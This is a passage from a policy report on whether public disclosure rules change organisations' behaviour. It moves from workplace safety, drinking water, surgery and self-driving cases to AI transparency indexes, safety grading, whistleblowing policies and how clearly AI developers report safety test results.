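The largest effect in this literature comes from a policy of naming offenders. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions). It didn't announce the cutoff.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment, in what economists call a regression discontinuity design. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first was more likely to end up in the newspaper. Johnson was mainly interested in other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, whose managers would probably have seen the story.

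OSHA didn't follow its press release rule perfectly, so a fine just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of neighbouring workplaces found an average of 0.40 fewer violations. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 / 0.24). That is a 73% drop from the average of 2.3 among neighbours of workplaces with fines below the cutoff, though the data are consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations.

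The study is best known for the claim that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) explains how Johnson reached this figure. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and found about 30% fewer violations than it otherwise would have. An earlier study had estimated that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The release was therefore equivalent to about 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194 inspections. The published figure of 210 presumably comes from unrounded numbers.

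This number is much less reliable than the finding behind it. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* conservatively estimated it at 40 or more. The draft also gave a range of 28% to 48% for the effect of an inspection, and using 28% would raise the number to about 333. The calculation also counts a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces, but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. And OSHA can't issue a press release until an inspection has found something serious.

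Another difficulty is that OSHA only finds violations where it inspects. If press releases prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, OSHA would have inspected those workplaces less often, which would have changed the sample, so Johnson repeated the analysis using only planned inspections. Fines still fell by a similar amount, but the estimate was less statistically certain. He also found fewer inspections triggered by deaths or very serious injuries, so employers probably did more than fix their paperwork.

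Johnson found that the effect on neighbouring workplaces depended heavily on workers' bargaining power. In counties where unions were strong, a press release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but the estimate was almost exactly zero where unions were weak. Johnson thinks employers improved safety when their workers could use the news to put pressure on them. Some managers may also have responded because they thought OSHA was cracking down.

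Customers sometimes responded to the publicity too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA under George W. Bush, doubted that press releases had such broad effects and told Safety+Health that there were too many other variables. Comparing companies on either side of the $40,000 cutoff addresses much of that objection, because those variables should be about the same in both groups. Foulke also complained that a company with a hundred minor violations would never be named, which the study does not address. The first Trump administration dropped the press release policy.

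### Water reports and an unsettled explanation

American water suppliers have had to provide their customers with a yearly report on contaminants since the late 1990s. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Total violations at the suppliers that mailed reports fell by 30% to 44% compared with the others. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, also by Bennear and Olmstead, reports that the more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%. These large suppliers had averaged only about one violation every two years, so the percentages are based on a fairly small number of violations.

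Comparing large suppliers to small ones is unreliable because they differ in many other ways. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) reexamined the question with national data, matching suppliers that had similar characteristics and similar records before the rule. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years observed. Mailing the report made little reliable difference compared with publishing it in a newspaper, so the requirement to disclose mattered more than how the report was delivered.

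This is puzzling because water customers have almost no way to punish a supplier. Nearly all suppliers are local monopolies, and people drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely affect sales. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought the most likely explanation was that suppliers feared complaints from voters. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from their own reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

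The national study, by contrast, suggests that suppliers were not responding to public pressure. If they had been, the response would probably have been larger where residents were richer or more politically inclined to complain, but Baker and colleagues found no such pattern. They now think learning and better internal processes are the most likely cause, although they had no data on what suppliers changed. If they are right, disclosure worked because suppliers had to prepare the report, whether or not anyone read it.

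Reported violations may have fallen because of how suppliers sampled their water rather than because the water got cleaner. Suppliers take their own samples, and earlier research found that some sampled strategically to avoid a violation. Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this because they would have had to go through paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers. The national database is also incomplete, with only about 76% of health violations according to a government audit. Baker and colleagues could test whether suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding so much disinfectant that they created other harmful chemicals, and they found no sign of it. Neither study measured whether fewer people got sick.

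### When the number improved and the conduct didn't

Heart surgery is the standard cautionary example for disclosure rules. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. In 2003, David Dranove and three colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs. Ho and colleagues summarise the study's conclusion as a loss of social welfare.

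Surgeons can lower their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients. A surgeon who operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 10 patients with a 15% risk will lose an average of 2.4 of the 100. If the surgeon turns the 10 away, the published death rate falls from 2.4% to 1%, but no operation has become safer, and 10 people go without surgery that might have saved them. The states adjusted their figures for how sick patients were, but they could only use what was in the records, and a surgeon examining a patient can see more than that. Dranove's data ended in 1994, so the study mostly covers the first reaction to the report cards. Surgeons and hospitals may have found better ways to respond later.

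For toxic chemicals, it is unclear how much pollution actually fell. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to publish how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year, and the reported total fell by nearly half in about a decade. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, but it is hard to credit to disclosure. The rule covered large factories everywhere, which left no good comparison group, and Congress also tightened ordinary air-pollution law in 1990. Factories also mostly estimate their releases, and the total counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't always show the large drops that factories reported.

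California's reports on self-driving cars are the closest technical parallel to AI safety data. Since the mid-2010s, companies that test these cars on public roads with a human driver on board have had to report their "disengagements" to the state each year. A disengagement is when the system fails or the driver has to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

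Each company has a lot of control over the resulting figure, even though it looks like a hygiene score. The company chooses where to drive, and an empty suburb produces fewer problems than central San Francisco. It also decides which takeovers were necessary for safety and which were only precautions. Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile in 2018, far more than its rivals, partly because it had logged nearly every takeover for some of that period. A company can also improve its figure by encouraging test drivers to wait longer before they take the wheel, which makes the testing more dangerous. Waymo and Cruise, two of the leading companies, said publicly in 2020 that the figure was a poor measure of safety.

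Cruise later reported one of the best figures in the state, at nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement in 2022. In October 2023 one of its driverless taxis struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. One accident doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were less safe than others, but the disengagement reports contained no sign of this kind of failure, and they didn't cover commercial service. There is also no way to tell whether the rule made any company more careful, because every company testing in California had to file reports.

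### Which features went with success

Researchers and policymakers usually recommend five features for a disclosure rule: a single comparable measure, information delivered when the reader is choosing, independent measurement, a discloser who can fix the problem, and a reader who can punish the discloser. The table covers all of these except the ability to fix the problem, because every discloser here had some.

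| Case | Same measure for all? | Arrives when the reader is deciding? | Who measures? | Who can punish? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, though inspectors vary | Yes | Government inspectors | Diners | Scores and revenue; no good evidence on illness |
| Mine-safety filings | Yes | Partly, in documents investors already read | Government inspectors | Investors | Citations and injuries fell |
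| Workplace press releases | Partly, through the size of the fine | No | Government inspectors | Workers, business customers | Neighbours' violations and serious accidents fell |
| Water reports | Yes | No | Mostly the supplier | Hardly anyone | Violations fell; health effects unknown |
| Heart surgery report cards | Yes | Sometimes | The state, from hospital records | Patients, referring doctors | Surgeons avoided sicker patients |
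| Toxic releases | Yes, but by weight | No | The factory | Investors, neighbours | Reported releases fell; real ones less certain |
| Disengagement reports | No | No | The company | The press | The ratio improved for some; effect on safety unknown |

The delivery column shows, surprisingly, that the two cases with the best evidence of fewer injuries didn't involve a consumer making a choice. Advocates of simple disclosure put great weight on reaching people as they choose, and doing so clearly affects what people do. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced interest in low-scoring San Francisco restaurants by 12%, and that a prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. However, seven cases can't establish much by themselves, and researchers picked them partly because they were interesting.

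In both cases, government inspectors decided what counted as a violation. Water violations fell even though suppliers did their own sampling, so independent inspectors seem to matter less for improving a number than for knowing what the improvement means. A mining company couldn't redefine a citation the way a car company could redefine a disengagement. But independent measurements can still be unreliable, as New York's inconsistent restaurant inspectors show.

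The evidence that readers' power to punish matters is stronger, because it comes from comparisons within a single study. Johnson studied the same kind of press release, issued by the same agency under the same policy, and found a large effect where workers had bargaining power and none where they didn't. The places with strong unions surely differed in other ways, but this is still better evidence than a comparison between mines and restaurants. The water study is the main counterexample, and it suggests that punishment isn't always necessary when organisations want to do well and the fixes are fairly easy.

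Both the failures and the successes, however, had a comparable measure. Surgeons' death rates were comparable, which is part of why surgeons avoided sick patients. A good measure puts more pressure on an organisation but doesn't determine how it responds. That depends on whether improving the underlying conduct is easier than improving the number in some other way. Phillip Leslie made a similar point about his restaurant study in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), warning that health insurers might chase a good grade even if it was based on the wrong criteria.

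The usual list of features omits an enforceable standard underneath the disclosure. Mines, workplaces and water suppliers all had detailed safety rules, regular monitoring and penalties before anyone publicised their records. Publicity added to the consequences of breaking existing rules. Bennear and Olmstead say explicitly that disclosure complemented water regulation and didn't replace it. None of these three studies shows what publicity would have done alone.

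### How frontier AI compares

Frontier developers do have some of the features found in cases where disclosure rules succeeded. They can fix many problems faster than a mine or a water supplier. They have business customers who could leave, as Starbucks did, and investors who read what they publish. Their most skilled staff are hard to replace, which might give those staff some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study, though nobody has tested this.

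There are also few frontier AI developers. A story about one developer's failure will reach all the others within hours, so the kind of deterrence Johnson found doesn't depend on a local newspaper. But much of the benefit in his study came from the hundreds of inspections that each press release influenced, and there are only a handful of AI firms to influence. Having so few firms also makes the effect very hard to measure. Johnson had 481 groups of neighbouring workplaces, and Christensen and colleagues could compare mines under the rule with mines outside it. The new AI laws apply to nearly every American frontier developer at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

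Fast product change may also make AI safety test scores hard to compare over time. Developers replace tests that have become too easy, and each new model can do things that the old tests didn't measure. A citation for an unsupported mine roof, by contrast, means much the same thing from one year to the next. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, noted that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It recommended combining disclosure with independent checks, under the motto "trust but verify".

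The rarity of the harm may be the hardest difference to overcome. The mining study is persuasive because it found a fall in injuries, which are common enough in mines to count. Food poisoning is much harder to measure. Ho and colleagues first looked at the Los Angeles data because they were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, and found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% improvement would be hard to detect. The catastrophes that the American AI laws target are much rarer than either. If disclosure halved the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise happen every ten years, it would take many decades of data to notice. So any study of frontier AI will probably have to rely on test results, near misses and changes in what developers do, which are closer to citations than to injuries.

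Near misses would be the most informative of these disclosures, but the American AI laws handle them differently from the rules that worked best. Mining companies had to tell investors about each imminent danger within days, and OSHA gave offenders' names to local newspapers. Frontier developers send their incident reports to a state office, and the public gets an anonymous summary once a year.

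## Whether public audits and rankings have moved AI companies

Outsiders began publishing comparable figures about AI companies years before any law required the companies to publish their own. Researchers audited face-analysis software in 2017, and since 2023 academics and campaigners have scored the developers of general-purpose models. The face-analysis audit is old, but it is still AI's closest equivalent to the before-and-after studies of mines and workplaces.

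### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++, sold software that guessed people's gender from photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on 1,270 photographs of members of African and European parliaments, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

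In December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed and told them when it would become public. They published it in February 2018 with the names included, and The New York Times covered it. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two products that the first audit had left out, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small company.

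| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors, everyone: 2017 → 2018 | Errors, darker-skinned women: 2017 → 2018 | Errors, lighter-skinned men: 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Untested → 6.6% | Untested → 22.5% | Untested → 0.0% |
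| Amazon | No | Untested → 8.7% | Untested → 31.4% | Untested → 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Error rates fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for darker-skinned people and by at most 4 points for lighter-skinned people.

The audit very probably caused some of the improvement. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the largest gains went to the group the audit had singled out. Some of the work may already have been under way, since IBM had a new version out 66 days after it received the paper.

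The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody ran the test on their products in 2017. Amazon's software might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos may have been reacting to Gender Shades too. The 2018 figures do show that a company could nearly close the gap by then, and that two sellers of similar products hadn't. Amazon's software misclassified about 85 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test, while Microsoft's misclassified about four.

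Outsiders ran the same test both times, which matters because a company may calculate its own results differently. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every guess.

It is less clear whether anyone became safer. Guessing gender is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person, which is the task that matters when police look for a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on matching photographs. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

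Fixing the problem also created new problems. IBM built a more diverse face-recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in it. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. More accurate software can be more useful for surveillance. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

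The biggest changes in conduct came later and had several causes. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters about face recognition. During the protests against police racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature. The audit gave campaigners good evidence, but the protests probably explain the timing of the 2020 decisions.

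Gender Shades clearly led the companies it audited to improve their scores, and it contributed to later decisions that arguably made people safer. It had advantages that an audit of a frontier model's safety may lack. The researchers could test the products as ordinary customers, without the companies' help. Better accuracy was also good for business, whereas a safeguard against biological weapons attracts few customers and may annoy some existing ones by blocking harmless requests.

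### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI developers on openness since October 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, out of 100. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The indicators cover how a company makes a model (such as how much computing hardware it used), the model itself (such as whether outsiders assess its risks) and what happens after release. The researchers send each company its draft scores and let it contest them before publishing.

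The index gives companies points for publishing information, so a developer that published a terrible result on a safety test could score the same as one that published an excellent result. The index therefore can't show whether anyone became safer, and the researchers don't use it for that.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index led companies to publish more, at least for a while. For the first edition, the researchers scored companies on whatever they could find in public, and the average was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators about six months later, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

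Cause and effect are unusually clear here, because the companies released the information in reports they wrote for the index. Some of it was substantial, such as the computing power used to train a flagship model, but the companies lost nothing by revealing other details. Several gained points, for example, by stating that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

The average score fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Only IBM and the business-software company Writer scored higher than the year before.

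However, the researchers had added indicators on new subjects and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several others harder to satisfy. A company that published the same facts in both years could have lost points. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall in scores came from these changes.

The 2024 and 2025 editions also scored different companies. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged about 22. The other nine averaged about 49, down from about 55 the year before. Their average therefore fell by 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average, though large gains by IBM and Writer partly offset bigger losses at other companies. The five largest American developers in the index lost 11 points on average.

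Some of the decline was certainly real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it didn't, which a stricter test can't explain. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from about 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own reports the year before. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of the decline in scores probably reflects less effort by the companies and not just a change in what they were willing to reveal.

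Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the table in 2025. Wan and colleagues theorize that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

The second half of this theory fits the record fairly well. In 2023 Meta had the highest score, at 54. By 2025 it was last among the six companies scored every year, and OpenAI had gone from second to fifth. Neither seems to have valued its position enough to defend it. The top companies in 2025 were IBM (with a score of 95), Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers might ask for this kind of information before they buy, but Anthropic and OpenAI have many of them too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

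The evidence that companies avoid the bottom is mixed. Amazon was in the lowest group in 2023 and has since moved to the middle, as the theory predicts. But AI21 Labs, a small company, was also in the lowest group and climbed much further. Mistral dropped into the bottom group in 2025. xAI, which develops frontier models but doesn't belong to the Forum, tied for last place with a score of 14 after declining to submit a report. The five Forum members may also have similar scores because they have similar products, lawyers and trade secrets.

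A better test would be whether the companies that scored worst in 2025 improve in the next edition, but no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to grade safety itself. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents, news reports, outside safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

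Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

The table compares these scores with those in the summer and winter 2025 editions of the *AI Safety Index* for the five large American developers.

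| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

These scores don't suggest that grading has had much effect. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose in the second half of 2025 and then stopped rising, Anthropic's hardly changed, and xAI's fell sharply. Small changes mean little, because they could come from one expert changing their mind or from the two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that the institute added in 2026.

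Ranks are even less reliable as evidence that a company responded to a bad result. Meta's score improved between December and July, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. But its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth, because the companies just above it had fallen.

A larger problem is that the grades combine how safe a company is with how much it says. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company can therefore score better or worse without changing how it builds or tests its models.

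Mistral, which came last and didn't answer the survey, told AFP that the index isn't suited to its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as those on monitoring, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, but releasing models this way doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

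### Whistleblowing policies, and who can take credit

Publishing whistleblowing policies is the best candidate for a practice that changed after the index scored it. These policies set out how employees can report a danger and how the company will protect them from retaliation. The index has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its policy and how good the policy is.

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the nonprofit The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025). That month AIWI began a campaign for the others to do the same. Its appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cited the AI Safety Index as evidence that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policies. In this small example of the action cycle, one organisation used another's scores to make a specific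 demand.

In November 2025, Anthropic still hadn't published a whistleblowing policy, but it had told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic has since published one. OpenAI then updated its own policy, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the update could put pressure on other companies to follow.

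The index probably helped, but the companies were under several other pressures at the time. AIWI's campaign had more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both protect whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI published its original policy even earlier, in response to a scandal in May 2024, when it emerged that the company had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares.

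One company, which AIWI hasn't named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine companies with published policies. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. That is a modest increase in publication, and companies also used the survey to disclose information they hadn't released before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the participation of five leading companies in the December 2025 survey as a win for transparency.

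A published policy doesn't show that employees can safely speak up. The index's reviewers found that even the best policies were weak on how the company would investigate a complaint. They also judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The clearest case was Meta, which got reasonable marks for the quality of its policy while enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

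### Weakened promises to pause

The 2026 index drew the most attention for its finding on a much more demanding promise, to stop developing or releasing a model that became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made this promise in some form. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four have weakened or abandoned it, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

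The companies made these changes while the institute was grading them about every six months, and safety frameworks were one of the six areas it graded. They might have retreated further without the grades, though nobody can check this. But the prospect of a lower grade clearly wasn't enough to stop them.

A company's grade may not fall when it drops a safety commitment. Anthropic's mark for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, even though the company had dropped its pause commitment in between. Reviewers liked other parts of the framework, including its detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews, but one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When a whole framework gets a single grade, several smaller improvements can make up for the loss of its most important promise, and someone who saw only the grade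 would conclude that the framework had got better.

The two cases fit the expectation that disclosure mostly prompts easy changes, since publishing a whistleblowing policy takes a few weeks of lawyers' time, while a developer that pauses could lose its position in the market. Other demanding or constraining recommendations have fared badly too. The institute has complained since earlier editions that developers rarely put numbers on their danger thresholds, and they still rarely do. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model in the 2026 index would help people cause serious harm.

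## Clear and opaque disclosure in AI safety documents

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox called disclosure clear if it reliably shows how an organisation behaves. Someone reading an AI developer's safety document can't watch the developer at work, but they can ask whether a statement is detailed enough that someone could discover if it were false.

Six checks cover most of what clear disclosure requires. The table applies them to a sentence from OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. In the introduction, OpenAI lists the most important things to know about its safety work. The first item begins "We trained these new models to respond safely" and adds that OpenAI used its existing infrastructure.

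| Check | What to look for | The GPT-Live sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A result, with the count behind it | None |
| Method | What the test was, who ran it, and which safeguards were on | Mentions shared infrastructure, but no test |
| Threshold | The result that the developer decided in advance would be too bad | None |
| Comparison | The same test on an earlier model, or on human experts | None |
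| Consequence | What the developer will do if the result crosses the threshold | None |
| Outside check | An outsider who ran the test or saw the evidence | None |

Nobody could show this sentence to be wrong, because a developer can train a model to respond safely and end up with one that often doesn't. System cards usually give their results further on, so this is a verdict on the sentence and not on the whole card. But many readers will stop at the introduction, and OpenAI could have put a result there. A clear version might read like this (the figures are invented):

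> In 2,000 simulated voice conversations in which a user seemed to be planning suicide, the new model broke our published policy in 14 (0.7%). Our previous voice model broke it in 30 of the same conversations (1.5%). Both models had their normal safeguards switched on. Before testing, we decided not to release a model that failed in more than 1% of conversations. An outside laboratory ran 500 conversations of its own and found 4 failures (0.8%). We will repeat the test every month, and if the rate passes 1%, we will switch off voice for conversations of this kind until we fix the problem.

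A reader could still object to this, but now has specific details to object to. If the model fails 14 times in 2,000, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so it may not be under the limit. The simulated users may also be easier to handle than real ones.

### Standards for reporting dangerous tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and includes 28 criteria and a three-page template. Some criteria correspond to the six checks above, and others concern how the developer reached its conclusion, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

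In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025 that predate it. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one developer and another 8 were at least partly met. But reporting on any single test was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's highest count for any test was 5 of 19.

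One of their examples shows how a number and a comparison can mislead when the method is unsuitable. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests that o3 was no better at this than o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably stopped being able to tell strong models apart. (OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.)

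The choice of comparison also affects what readers can learn. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and arguably matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so this comparison is imperfect.

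The most serious gap is that none of the three developers named a result that would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. If a developer concludes that a model is safe enough after it scores 60%, but doesn't say what score would have worried it, readers can't tell whether the test could have led to any other conclusion. The developers also gave no example questions and didn't fully explain how they tried to get the model to perform its best. Newer system cards may do better on all of these points.

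### A precise number with nothing to compare it to

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its users were in mental distress, though no rival had to do the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week.

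The figures pass the first check easily but fail most of the others. Deepfake Watch reported that Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, complained in The New York Times that the company had not compared the figures with rates from the previous few months. According to DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he wanted regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI also did not say what level would be too high or what it would do if the figures rose.

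OpenAI published before-and-after figures for how well its model responded to these users, but its data on the users themselves covered only one point in time. It estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide, the new model complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, up from 77%.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated that snapshot by early December 2026. Its February follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), contained no new figures on distress. In October 2026 the company reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Its first report on teenage users, published the same month, gave figures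 on how long they spend on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether more or fewer users are in crisis than in 2025. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blamed this kind of gap largely on deliberate opacity by big technology companies.

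A second snapshot would help only if OpenAI produced it the same way. Suppose 500 of every million users are in crisis, and the company's software catches 400 of them but wrongly flags 300 people who are fine. The company would report 700 in a million, or 0.07%. If it then improved the software so that it wrongly flagged only 100 people, the published figure would fall to 0.05% although just as many users were in crisis. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on the figures for such rare events, and that later figures might not be comparable. It could deal with this by running the old and new software on the same month of conversations and publishing both results.

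OpenAI had less to gain from publishing a second figure than from publishing the first. By October 2026 it faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from one of its older models, and a higher second figure would have helped the plaintiffs. Nobody outside the company knows whether this risk affected its decision.

### Promises with room to manoeuvre

Safety frameworks mostly contain promises rather than results, so thresholds and consequences matter more in them than numbers about a particular model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

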